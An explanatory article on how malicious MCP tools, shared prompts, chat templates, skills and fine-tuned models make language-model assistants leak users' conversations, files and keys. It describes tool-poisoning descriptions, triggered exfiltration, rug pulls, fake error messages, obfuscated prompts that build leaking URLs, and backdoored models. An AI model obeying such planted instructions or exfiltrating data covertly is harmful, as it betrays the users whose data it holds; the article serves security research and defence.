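# How malicious tools and prompt templates make language models leak data to their providers

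## What does a tool provider write, and what does it receive?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can use tools, which are outside programs that look up the weather, search a database or send an email for the user. To use a tool, a model reads text that the tool's provider wrote and sends data to the provider. A dishonest provider can word the text so that the model sends more data than the task needs, such as the user's prompt or earlier parts of the conversation, while the user sees an ordinary answer.

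A language model only turns text into more text. A second program, the host application, assembles what the model reads, carries out the tool calls that the model writes and shows the results to the user. The ChatGPT app and code editors with built-in assistants are host applications. All the text that the model reads at one step is its context, which usually consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the host application's developer), the conversation so far, the definitions of the available tools and whatever those tools have returned. The tool provider writes a tool's definition, runs its server and receives the data that the host application sends to that server.

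### The Model Context Protocol

In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, which worked only with OpenAI's own product. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and that December Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. In the release announcement, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). OpenAI has since reused the word "plugin" for packages in ChatGPT's directory, which may contain an MCP server, written task instructions known as skills, or both.

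Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host application creates a client for each outside service, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server is the provider's program, which may run on a distant machine or as a process on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *MCP server*, a short introduction for developers, lists four things that a server can offer: tools, which the model can call; resources, which are data that the client can read; prompts, which are reusable templates; and instructions, which are general guidance on using the server. A weather lookup needs only a tool, but the provider writes all four, and each can bring the provider's words into the model's context.

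### One weather lookup, step by step

Suppose a woman in New York tells an assistant that she has lupus, which sunlight can make worse, and asks about her new medication. A few messages later, she asks whether it is cloudy outside.

When the host application connects to the weather server, the client requests a list of tools and the server returns a tool definition that the provider wrote. The sample definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has a name ("get_weather"), a one-line description (the tool gets current weather information for a location) and one required parameter, "location", described as a city name or zip code. The host application puts this definition into the model's context alongside the conversation, so the provider's words reach the model before any call takes place, even if the model never calls the tool.

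Next, the model chooses a tool. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can pick one based on the user's request without the user naming it. It then writes the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each parameter. Here the argument is "New York". The model has its whole context available when it writes the arguments, including the mention of lupus. The parameter accepts any plain text, so the note about cities and zip codes is only guidance, and a longer passage would pass the same format check.

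The host application then sends the arguments to the server. This is the last point at which software on the user's side can stop or alter the data. The Model Context Protocol says that clients "SHOULD" show tool inputs to the user before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". In a technical standard, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host application can meet the standard's requirements and still send the arguments without showing them to anyone.

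The server returns a tool response, which in the published sample reports 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host application adds this text to the context, and the model reads it and answers the user. OpenAI's *Reference* explains that in ChatGPT a provider can also split its response. Two fields go to both the model and the tool's on-screen component, and a third goes only to the component. The first two give the provider a second chance, after the tool definition, to put text in the model's context.

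| Text | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, including the lupus | User and model | User, host application, model |
| Tool definition | Tool provider | Tool provider, host application, model; the user if the host application displays it |
| Tool arguments ("New York") | Model | Model, host application, tool provider; the user if the host application displays them |
| Tool response | Tool provider | Tool provider, host application, model; the user if the host application displays it |
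| Final answer | Model | Model, host application, user |

### What reaches an honest provider

The arguments give the weather provider only the city. They leave out the illness, the medication, the user's question as she phrased it, the system prompt and anything that other tools returned. The Model Context Protocol is designed for this separation. One of its architectural principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. OpenAI describes a similar limit for widgets, the small interfaces that a provider can display inside a ChatGPT conversation: a widget can use only what passes through tool calls or what the user explicitly gives it.

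Some information does travel around the arguments. The July 2026 version did away with lasting sessions between client and server, so every request now carries its own description of the sender: the protocol version, the client's name and version, and the features it supports. ChatGPT adds more. According to OpenAI, a tool call can include:

- the user's language and a hint about the device or browser;
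- a coarse location, with city, region, country, time zone and coordinates;
- anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and, where there is one, the organisation.

None of this reveals the lupus. But the conversation identifier lets a provider connect several calls from the same chat, and a series of lookups can suggest more than any single one. If the woman then asked the same service for the ultraviolet index and shaded walking routes, the provider could begin to guess why.

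OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which apply to everything in ChatGPT's directory, advise providers not to include a city field in a tool's parameters. Providers should instead take the location from the data that ChatGPT attaches to the call, where OpenAI can apply its consent controls. The provider of a weather tool that follows this advice could receive no arguments and still learn that the user is in New York. The guidelines also prohibit requests for the full conversation history, for raw transcripts and for broad fields added "just in case", and they forbid a server to reconstruct or infer the chat log. A provider that breaks the rules can lose its place in the directory. The rules do not change what a tool call can technically carry, and they do not apply to tools that a user installs from elsewhere.

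Under the current protocol, a server can also answer a call by requesting more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. In the specification's example, the weather tool asks for the user's GitHub username. This differs from data that the model adds on its own because the user sees the question and can decline to answer. An older feature, sampling, lets a server request text from the client's model, and another, roots, lets the client indicate which locations in the user's file system are relevant. The maintainers deprecated both in July 2026, but according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, they will keep working for at least twelve months.

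Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContextLeak* that a tool running on the user's own computer may inherit the assistant's permission to open files. Its code could then read whatever the assistant keeps on disk between tasks, which may include a memory of the user's preferences, a collection of reference documents and the list of installed tools. The tool typically has no direct access to the current prompt or the ongoing conversation unless the model passes them as arguments. A remote tool normally has no access to the files either, so it receives only the arguments and the details that the host application attaches.

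### What a dishonest provider has to change

A provider that wants the conversation must therefore get the model to write it into the arguments. Jia and colleagues identify three conditions for the theft. The model must select the malicious tool, it must pass the contents of its context as arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. With a remote tool, an ordinary call meets the third condition because it delivers the arguments to the provider's server. The first two depend on how the model interprets the text in its context, and the provider writes part of that text.

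In the attack that Jia and colleagues study, someone publishes a tool on a public listing site and waits for users to install it. The attacker knows which assistant the victims use but has not seen their prompts, conversations or other tools, and does not need to know which model the assistant runs on. The attacker therefore has to write a single tool definition that works on different conversations, such as one about lupus and one about a company merger. They can test the definition by running a private copy of the assistant with invented users and observing which arguments the assistant produces.

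A malicious provider could receive much more than a city name, because prompts and conversations can contain details about health conditions, finances, personal relationships and confidential work. The list of installed tools may also reveal a user's profession or employer, and an attacker could use it to find other tools that might be worth exploiting.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It is called tool poisoning when a provider puts such text in its own tool's definition. The text need not read like a command. Jia and colleagues wrote definitions that present the user's information as something the tool needs to work correctly, leaving the model to infer that it should include that information. Such a definition is hard to tell apart from that of an honest tool that requests a lot of data. The only difference may be whether the tool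 has any real use for what it requests.

Prompt injection also occurs where every provider is honest. For example, a stranger may plant instructions in a web page that the assistant's tool fetches, and the planted text then enters the context as part of the tool response. This attack and a malicious provider's attack both exploit the model's tendency to follow text in its context. However, the stranger's text arrives only if some tool retrieves it, and the stranger does not run the server that receives the tool's arguments. The stranger therefore needs another way to get data out, such as an email tool that the model can be led to misuse. A malicious provider does not need one, because it both writes text that the model reads and runs the server that receives the model's arguments. It is also the party that would otherwise be expected to check the tool's output for planted instructions, so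 a safeguard that relies on the provider's care offers no protection against it.

### Text in the context and text in the model

Two kinds of data could in principle leave through a tool's arguments. One is text in the context, such as the woman's remark about lupus. The model has access to that remark only while it is in the context, or in a memory that the host application loads into the context. The other is memorised training data, meaning passages from its training text that the model can reproduce closely. These are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and remain there whatever the user types.

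*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the leakage of training data, which it traces to the model itself, from the theft of users' information, which it traces to how models, users and other software interact. Removing every private record from the training data would not protect the woman in New York, because her illness entered the system when she typed it.

The evidence for leaks of text in the context also differs from the evidence for leaks of memorised training data. Jia and colleagues tested the first directly by giving assistants simulated prompts, conversation histories and tool lists, then examining what they wrote into a malicious tool's arguments. The established finding on training data is that people can extract it by querying a model themselves. Du and colleagues cite work that recovered large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model,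 by prompting it repeatedly with different openings, and other work in which models disclosed names, addresses and phone numbers. Cui and colleagues claimed in a 2024 taxonomy of risks that a tool provider could extract training data too. The provider's text would have to trigger the recall, and the model would then have to copy the recalled passage into an argument. The experiments on direct querying do not establish that either step would occur.

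## Where in a tool can a provider hide instructions?

A tool provider can put instructions in the names and descriptions of the tool and its parameters, in the tool's responses, and in its error messages.

| Place | When the model reads it | What the user normally sees | Must the model call the tool first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | When the host application loads the tool | The name, and often a shortened description or none | No |
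| Parameter names and descriptions | When the host application loads the tool | The names, if the host application displays arguments; rarely the descriptions | No |
| Response | After a call | Usually only the model's answer | Yes |
| Error message | After a failed call | Usually only the model's answer | Yes |

A model can read an instruction without sending any data. Data leaves only when the model calls the provider's tool or the provider gets the data out through someone else's tool. The woman in New York could connect a poisoned weather tool, never ask about the weather, and reveal nothing to the weather server.

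### The name and description

*MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a setup in which Claude Desktop inserts tool definitions into the system prompt each time it starts. The provider's text therefore appears next to text written by the host application's developer.

A tool's name can also carry text, but the 64-character limit leaves little room, and the name is more useful to attackers as a disguise. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models against working malicious tools. They gave some tools a trusted tool's name plus a suffix, to get the model to call the wrong one, and began other tools' descriptions with praise for the tool. Both tricks can get a tool called more often, but Jia and colleagues point out that attacks on selection do not control what the model then writes into the arguments.

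A provider can put detailed requests in a tool's description. The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025 with a working example. Its researchers built a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a free-text side note, which addition doesn't need. In the description, they asked the model to read two private files on the user's computer and copy the contents into the side note. One was a settings file of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Such files typically hold credentials for other servers. The other was an SSH key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to other computers. The researchers also asked the model not to mention the files and to talk about arithmetic instead.

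Cursor's assistant read both files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a summary with the tool's name, and even the expanded view hid the key.

Invariant Labs claimed that the attack would work on any host application that doesn't properly check or display tool descriptions, and it listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the affected providers. However, all the experiments in that post used Cursor. They show that the attack could work on a popular product in April 2025, but Invariant Labs didn't report how many attempts it made, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

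A provider can sometimes hide instructions from the user even when a program displays the whole tool description. Text terminals obey certain control characters, known as ANSI escape codes, instead of displaying them. A provider can use these codes to make instructions invisible on the screen while the model still reads them. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that version 0.2.76 of Anthropic's command-line assistant Claude Code did not filter these codes out of tool descriptions or outputs.

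### Waiting for a trigger

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, also from April 2025, describes an attack that targets the conversation itself. In the description of a supposed spelling and compliance checker, the firm instructed the model to call the tool once the words "thank you" appeared anywhere in the conversation, and to pass on everything up to that point, including what other tools had returned. The trigger is in place before the user types anything. Trail of Bits published the description but no success rates.

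A trigger makes the theft harder to notice because the tool behaves normally most of the time. If the tool collected the conversation on every call, a user who glanced at a few confirmation dialogs, or a reviewer who tried the tool before approving it, might wonder why a spelling checker needed so much text. With a trigger, the reviewer may never type the phrase, and the user may see only one odd call in a long chat. Attackers have good reason to keep suspicious calls rare because, according to Trail of Bits, getting a malicious server into circulation can take a lot of work, which the attacker loses once a single researcher spots the intrusion.

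The provider can also choose a trigger that picks out valuable conversations. Trail of Bits suggests strings formatted like bank account numbers or cloud service secret keys. A provider interested in health data could wait for the name of a disease, and the woman's remark about lupus would then set off the theft. The tool could keep collecting such conversations for weeks or months if the user left it installed. But a trigger hides only the tool's behaviour, and anyone who reads the full description can still find the instruction there.

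### How one server's description can redirect another server's tool

Although each server has its own connection, the host application puts all their definitions into the same context, where the model reads them together.

Researchers saw a plugin's description change ChatGPT's behavior before MCP existed. For *LLM Platform Security* (2024), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 ChatGPT plugins, and a few later ones, in June and July 2023. One of them, AMZPRO, helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its own description contained an instruction to reply only in English. ChatGPT normally answered in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered in English for the rest of the session, even though the user never used the plugin.

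Iqbal and colleagues noted that the risky behaviour they found might come from bugs or poor design as well as malice. An instruction to use English does little harm, but it worried them because it also affected conversations unrelated to the plugin. A malicious provider with the same influence could try to obtain the user's conversation history or list of installed plugins.

Invariant Labs showed how a provider could use this influence to steal data. It connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The researchers claimed in the adding tool's description that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor's assistant sent the emails there, even though the user had named a different recipient.

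A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack on a user's private messages. The assistant had access to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could list chats and send messages, and to a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The researchers used that tool's description to instruct the model to send any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and attach the chats it had already retrieved. Cursor's assistant did so without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool. The attack could take only messages already in the context, but isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped it, because the data left through WhatsApp.

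The user still had to approve the outgoing message. Cursor's dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number as the recipient and what looked like a short greeting as the message. The stolen text was past the right edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have revealed it.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this kind of attack "line jumping", because the provider's text affects the model before the user has any tool call to approve. In the firm's example, a tool description made the model add a command to everything it ran on the user's computer, which opened the user's home folder to other accounts on the machine. Claude Desktop and other host applications followed the instruction when using other servers' tools. Many code editors let users turn off approval for commands. Trail of Bits argues that even users who leave it on can struggle to spot a harmful addition, because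 they often consult an assistant about things they do not know well.

Web browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP attacks and defences, notes that the protocol has no built-in equivalent to keep different providers' data apart.

### Parameter names and descriptions

During approval, a user may see a parameter's name but usually doesn't see its description. Cursor's dialog, for instance, labelled the two parts of the WhatsApp message "recipient" and "message".

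In May 2025 a researcher at the security company CyberArk tested which parts of a parameter list can carry an instruction. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, changed an adding tool one field at a time and ran it in Cursor, with these results:

- When he put the instruction in the field that states a parameter's type, such as number or text, Cursor rejected the tool as invalid.
- When he put it in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor refused the call because it contained an unknown parameter.
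- When he added a field that the tool's format does not include, the model read the field and followed the instruction.
- When he named a parameter after the contents of a private key file, the model supplied the contents, even though the description mentioned only adding two numbers.

In the last test, no sentence instructed the model. It inferred what the tool seemed to need from the name alone. The two failures came from Cursor's checks, not from any caution by the model, and Kosman points out that the protocol does not require every host application to check types so strictly.

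*Log-To-Leak* (2026) adds a parameter's default value to the places where a provider can hide instructions. Its attack still works only if the host application shows the tool's description to the model and allows the call without a separate authorisation check that would reject it.

In a related test, Zhang and colleagues added parameters unrelated to a tool's task. This attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases on average, more often than any other in their benchmark. However, their example parameter is for the name of the language model in use. That is much less sensitive than a user's illness, so the figure may overstate how readily models would give up private information.

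A provider may also be able to collect extra data through an ordinary parameter by requesting more than the tool needs. Iqbal and colleagues gave the example of a plugin that requests the user's entire question when a few keywords would do. They counted 35 plugins with the potential to harvest user data, a category that included such broad requests and compulsory accounts. The weather provider could replace "location" with a field for the user's full request, and the model might then include the user's reason for asking.

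### Definitions that change after approval

A provider can change a tool's definition after a user has read and approved it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server first supplied a harmless description of its fact-of-the-day tool, then switched to the malicious one on its second launch, after the user had approved the tool. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". Invariant Labs found that some host applications showed users the original description but did not tell them when it changed. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) argued that host applications should show users the original description and tell them if it changes.

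Willison also noted that most MCP servers at the time were programs that people installed on their own computers. With such a server, the tool's definition, or the code that produces it, is stored on the user's disk. A careful user can search that code for a delayed switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, compare a new version with the old one, or decline to update.

Users can't read the code that runs on a remote server. The provider can change a tool's definition at any time without issuing a new version, and can send different definitions to different people. Invariant Labs observed that such a server could attack only during a short period or only a chosen group of users. A reviewer who requests the definition the next day, or from another account, may then receive the harmless text. Users can inspect a local program's code, but this helps much less if the program updates itself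 or downloads its tool descriptions from the internet. Whether the tool is remote or local, the host application receives each new definition and could compare it with the approved one.

Microsoft (2026) describes how such a change could affect a company. A finance team builds an assistant to help analysts with suppliers' invoices and connects it to the company's list of approved suppliers, to email and to an outside server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody separately reviews its security.

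Later, a developer of the outside server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. Among what look like formatting rules, the developer adds an instruction to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the assistant's next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. The change takes effect immediately unless the company's settings require a new approval. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. Using only permissions that the company granted, the assistant retrieves the invoices and sends the summary along with its request, and the server replies that the supplier's details are valid.

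This is a worked example, not an account of a particular break-in. Microsoft wrote on 30 June 2026 that the techniques had been "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it didn't name any affected organisation or say how many cases there were. The post also recommends Microsoft's own security products. It is evidence that a large security team considers the threat real, but it doesn't show how often such attacks occur or succeed.

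### Responses

A provider can put its instruction in a tool's response without putting anything malicious in its definition. *ClawGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for assistants that use tools, lists returned content alongside the tool description as a route for malicious servers. The model reads the response only after writing the arguments for that call, so the provider must get it to make another call before any more data can leave.

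Iqbal and colleagues included malicious responses in their taxonomy as a way to take over a ChatGPT session, but AMZPRO demonstrated only the route through the description. In *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a service returns false information. They altered weather data, Wikipedia text and news articles before GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini read them. The attack succeeded in about nine cases out of ten when they replaced locations or temperatures in the weather data, but in only about one in ten when they inserted false names into news articles. Because the experiment measured wrong answers, it shows that models often accepted a provider's response as fact. It doesn't show whether they would obey a command in the response or send private data back.

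In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested tools that contained commands for the model. Some returned a message, written as if it came from the user, that gave the model a more urgent task. Others carried a notice that they had been replaced and that the model should use a second tool. A provider that runs both tools can keep suspicious requests out of the first and collect the data through the second.

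*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) covers a case where the second tool belongs to someone else. A "puppet server" returns text that steers the assistant towards a tool that can do more, such as send email. The benchmark counts the attack as a success only when its records link the malicious server to an actual leak or unauthorised action.

It is unclear whether models are less likely to follow instructions in a tool's response than in its description. Invariant Labs also tried its WhatsApp attack with a message from a stranger, which reached the model through the honest WhatsApp tool's response. The researchers found this slightly harder and had to adapt the text to its surroundings. They suggested that developers may train models to give less weight to tool responses. GPT-5's results in Zhang and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. The model carried out about half of the attacks placed in descriptions,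 but only 0.33% of those placed in responses that imitated a user's message. Across all ten models, however, the average was about 20% for descriptions and 46% for these responses. The tests included tasks such as terminating a program, so they measure how often models follow planted instructions more than how often they leak data.

### Error messages

An error message gives the model a reason to make the second call that the attacker needs. When a tool reports that something is missing, a helpful assistant will usually supply it and try again, so a dishonest provider can invent an error and choose what is missing. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for assistants that handle everyday services, includes such fabricated errors. In one, a false report that an account is frozen leads the assistant to ask the user for a payment card's security code, though the user would at least see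 that request.

Kosman's version hides the instruction in an error message. He built a calculator with a harmless description. The model's first call returned an error message that the calculator needed the contents of the user's private key file. The model read the file with a tool from another server and repeated the call with the key included. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so the user saw almost nothing. This attack works only if the assistant can open files. A provider that wants the conversation would not need a file tool, because the conversation is already in the context.

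Kosman then moved the false error out of the tool. He wrote a local weather tool that only passed a date to an outside weather service and returned the reply. The service rejected a request that contained only a date and asked for the private key as well. Once the model had added the key, the service returned a temperature. The tool's description and local code were harmless, so a user who inspected both would have found nothing wrong. The operator of such a service could also return normal weather reports while developers tested the tool and send false errors only after detecting real use.

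## How can a shared prompt or template send data away?

People also use prompt templates, which are reusable prompts that someone else wrote and that aren't part of any tool. The woman in New York might find one online, advertised as a way to turn a rambling chat into a clear letter to a doctor, and paste it into the conversation where she mentioned her lupus.

Whoever wrote that template has an advantage over a provider who hides instructions in a tool's response. A model may give a tool's response less weight than the user's message, but a template the user pastes in is part of that message. If a developer copies the template into an application's system prompt, the model treats it as the developer's instructions in every conversation. The model is meant to follow instructions from users and developers, and it has no sign that a stranger wrote these.

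Unlike a tool provider, a template's author has no server that normally receives data. The template therefore needs another way to send data out, such as a tool call, a web address that the host application loads, or a redirected connection to the model. People also share other components that can carry instructions or settings, and these differ in how much they depend on the model to send data out.

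| What people borrow | What its author controls | How private data can leave | Must the model follow an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Part of the user's or developer's instructions | A tool call or a loaded web address | Yes |
| Shared agent with settings | Where the application sends its requests | The request itself | No |
| Chat template in a model file | Text added to what the model reads | A tool call or a loaded web address | Yes |
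| Agent skill | Instructions, sometimes with code | A tool call, a loaded web address or the skill's code | Yes, unless the code sends the data |
| Fine-tuned model | The model's parameters | A tool call | No, because training has built in the behaviour |

### A tool that opens web pages

A web address can carry data. If an assistant opens an address ending in "lupus" on an attacker's site, the site's server can record the word even if no such page exists. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) chose this method because most of the assistants they surveyed had a tool for opening web addresses.

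They built an assistant on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it such a tool. They then wrote a malicious prompt to make the model put keywords from a conversation into a web address on the attacker's site. They added this prompt to the end of 100 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and tried each one three times. The model wrote a correctly formed tool call about 80% of the time, and about 90% of the words it included came from the conversation. With a version of the prompt in plain English, it wrote a correct call 72% of the time.

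Prompts in plain English worked less well on GLM-4, a smaller open model, producing a correct call in 32% or 64% of attempts, depending on the required address format. Prompts that the researchers had tuned by computer raised those rates to 92% and 87%.

### An unreadable prompt and a loaded image

If a prompt plainly asks the model to collect personal details, the user may read that request before pasting it. Fu and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to find prompts that work on the model but look like corrupted text to a person. An attacker could present such a prompt as useful, and the user could judge it only by its description. People already share odd-looking prompts that a computer has tuned for harmless purposes.

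The search works on a set of sample conversations. Let *c* be a conversation, *x* the malicious prompt and *y* the output that the attacker wants, which is a web address containing details from *c*. The search tries to reduce

L(x) = −log P(y | c, x),

averaged over the samples. P is the probability that the model writes *y* after reading *c* and *x*, so a lower value of L means a more reliable attack. Because *y* differs from one conversation to the next, the prompt has to make the model pick out the right details, and a prompt that produced one fixed sentence would fail. The researchers gave extra weight to the opening of the address, where a single wrong character would break it.

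The search starts from a readable request and replaces small pieces of it, keeping replacements that lower L. The researchers could bar English words as replacements, which pushed the result towards a jumble of scripts and symbols. This method needs access to the model's parameters, so they ran it on Mistral Nemo, an open model from Mistral. They then tried the finished prompt on LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, assuming that its model was similar.

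In LeChat, the data left in a request for an image. Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a simple code that can include a picture by giving its web address. LeChat's interface loaded such pictures automatically, so when the model wrote an image address containing the user's details, the interface sent those details to the attacker's server in its request for the picture.

Fu and colleagues tested the attack on 25 conversations about job, visa and other applications, with an average of 7.4 personal details each. They filled in fake details where the originals were missing. They also tested ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. The last two columns of the table below count only the conversations in which the model wrote a working address.

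| Model and prompt | Conversations with a working address | Share of sent terms that were personal details | Share of personal details sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, unreadable prompt | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% |
| LeChat, unreadable prompt | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, better unreadable prompt | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

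In their abstract, the researchers report a success rate of nearly 80% for the LeChat attack, but the closest figure in their detailed results is 79.8%, for the model they ran themselves. On LeChat, every conversation leaked something, but the attacker received only about two fifths of the personal details. Daily usage limits also kept the product tests small, with one attempt per conversation. A second unreadable prompt obtained no personal details from ChatGLM, possibly because the product used a different model from the open one the researchers had used to tune the prompt. They acknowledged that the method may not work on closed models with no similar open version.

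The researchers told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Four days later Mistral stopped LeChat from loading external images, and the researchers confirmed that this blocked the leak. Willison (2024) argued that every chat interface should restrict images this way. The model is still as easy to mislead as before and may still write the address, but the interface no longer sends a request there.

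Even when images are blocked, a model with a web tool can still send data out in a web address. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, put instructions in a web page that a user asked ChatGPT 5.2 to summarise. ChatGPT then opened an address containing a fictitious user's birthday, which appeared in the researchers' server log. The attacker in this case wrote the web page, not a prompt the user had borrowed. The researchers presented the leak as a proof of concept and gave no success rate.

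### AgentSmith and the redirected connection

An application that uses a commercial model sends each request to the company that runs the model. Anyone who can redirect those requests can read everything in them.

LangSmith, a platform from the software company LangChain, lets developers build and test applications that use language models. Its public library, Prompt Hub, offered prompts and agents that other people had written. An agent's settings could include a proxy, a server that sits between the application and the model. Developers could use the proxy legitimately to try a prompt on any model that accepted requests in OpenAI's format.

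Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal of Noma Security found that an author could enter the address of their own server and then share the agent. They named the flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News (2025) quoted their account of how the theft would work:

1. The attacker publishes an agent with the malicious proxy already in its settings.
2. A user finds it in the library, presses "Try It" and types a prompt.
3. The request goes to the attacker's server, along with any documents, images or voice recordings and the user's OpenAI API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid account.
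4. If the user copies the agent into a company's workspace, the proxy setting comes with it and the leak continues.

This attack can work without giving the model a malicious instruction, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent it. The attacker receives the whole request, not only what the model writes into a tool's arguments. If the woman in New York used such an agent, her remark about lupus would reach the agent's author even if the model never called a tool. The attacker could also use the API key to run up charges on her account or try to reach other data stored there.

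Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain released a fix on 6 November. The platform now warns users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy. LangChain said the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base", in a statement quoted in BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*. The flaw's severity score of 8.8 out of 10 reflects how much damage an attack could do. The Hacker News named no victims.

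An advisory dated 13 May 2026 described a similar weakness in the software kit that developers use to fetch LangSmith prompts from their own code (GitLab, *CVE-2026-45134*, 2026). According to OSV's *LangSmith SDK* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a downloaded prompt could set the model's web address or a proxy. An application that used such a prompt without checking it might send the attacker its system prompt, its users' messages, retrieved documents and its passwords for the model service.

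Because these settings were a supported feature, OSV advises developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text". The kit now refuses to fetch another account's public prompt unless the developer explicitly allows it. OSV recommends allowing it only after reviewing the prompt itself, since trusting the account that published it is not enough. The block doesn't cover prompts from the developer's own organisation, and an intruder with a stolen key could alter those.

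### Chat templates inside model files

Some people avoid outside model services by downloading an open model and running it themselves. The download usually includes a chat template, which is a small program rather than a prompt that someone pastes in. Each time the model produces an answer, the template joins the system prompt and the messages into the single text that the model reads, and marks who wrote each part. In GGUF, a common format for downloadable models, the template is in the same file as the model.

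An attacker can take a sound model, change only its template and republish the file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* calls this a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and notes that the attacker needs no access to the model's training or to the victim's computers. Like a poisoned tool description, the altered template can have a trigger, so that it adds an instruction only when a chosen phrase appears in the conversation.

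*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes tests of such templates across 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The template acts after the application has checked the user's input and before the model reads it, so a filter that examines the user's message would find nothing wrong, and neither would a developer who reread the system prompt. Fogel claims that the attack also gets past runtime monitoring, but that seems too broad for data theft, since a monitor could still examine the tool calls that the model writes afterwards.

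Someone who wants to check a template has to look inside the downloaded file. Pillar Security, the company that disclosed the problem in July 2025, warned that an attacker can make a model's web page display a clean template while the file contains a poisoned one. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that there are hundreds of thousands of public GGUF files.

A poisoned template can change a model's answers on any computer, but the instruction it adds can't send data by itself. Like a pasted prompt, it needs a tool or an interface that loads web addresses. On a machine with no network connection, a user asking about her medication might get bad advice, but her conversation would stay on the machine.

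### Agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an assistant loads for a particular type of task. For example, a skill might explain how to prepare a company's expense claims or how to write letters to doctors.

The host application can record each tool call, with its arguments and response. A skill's text is added to the model's instructions, so the application can record that it loaded the skill, but no separate call shows the model using it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which describes a white paper by Noma, treats this as the main difference between skills and tools. An investigator may see that the assistant deleted a file or sent an email, but have to guess which instruction led to it.

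Suppose the letter-writing skill directs the assistant to look up each clinic with a particular search service and to include the patient's history in the query. The log would show an ordinary search with an unusually long query. The history might be in the query because the skill called for it, because of how the woman phrased her request, or because the model added it without being told to. If the skill's author also runs the search service, the author receives the history just as any dishonest tool provider would.

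Skills are harder than tool definitions to change after approval because they are usually fixed files that someone has to update by hand. Attackers have already placed malicious skills in public registries, so it is worth reading a skill's instructions before installing it. Any code in the package needs a separate check because it may be able to send files without involving the model.

### A model trained to leak

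Prompts, templates and skills all contain text or settings that a reviewer can examine, even if the text makes no sense to a person. An attacker can avoid leaving such text by training the behaviour into the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on chosen examples) and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. The attacker also runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service. The victim downloads the model and connects it to two common kinds of tool, one that stores details about the user between chats and one that can send requests to the internet.

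When the user's question contains certain words, the model first calls the memory tool to retrieve stored details, such as a name, a location and earlier conversations. It then encodes these details as a string of letters and numbers and sends the string to the attacker's server in the address of what looks like a search request. The server can return relevant information, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

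The trigger is one to five ordinary words, which can appear anywhere in the question. For a model aimed at people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, one trigger was "memory" and "care" together. The researchers generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger and mixed in harmless ones so that the model would behave normally when no trigger was present.

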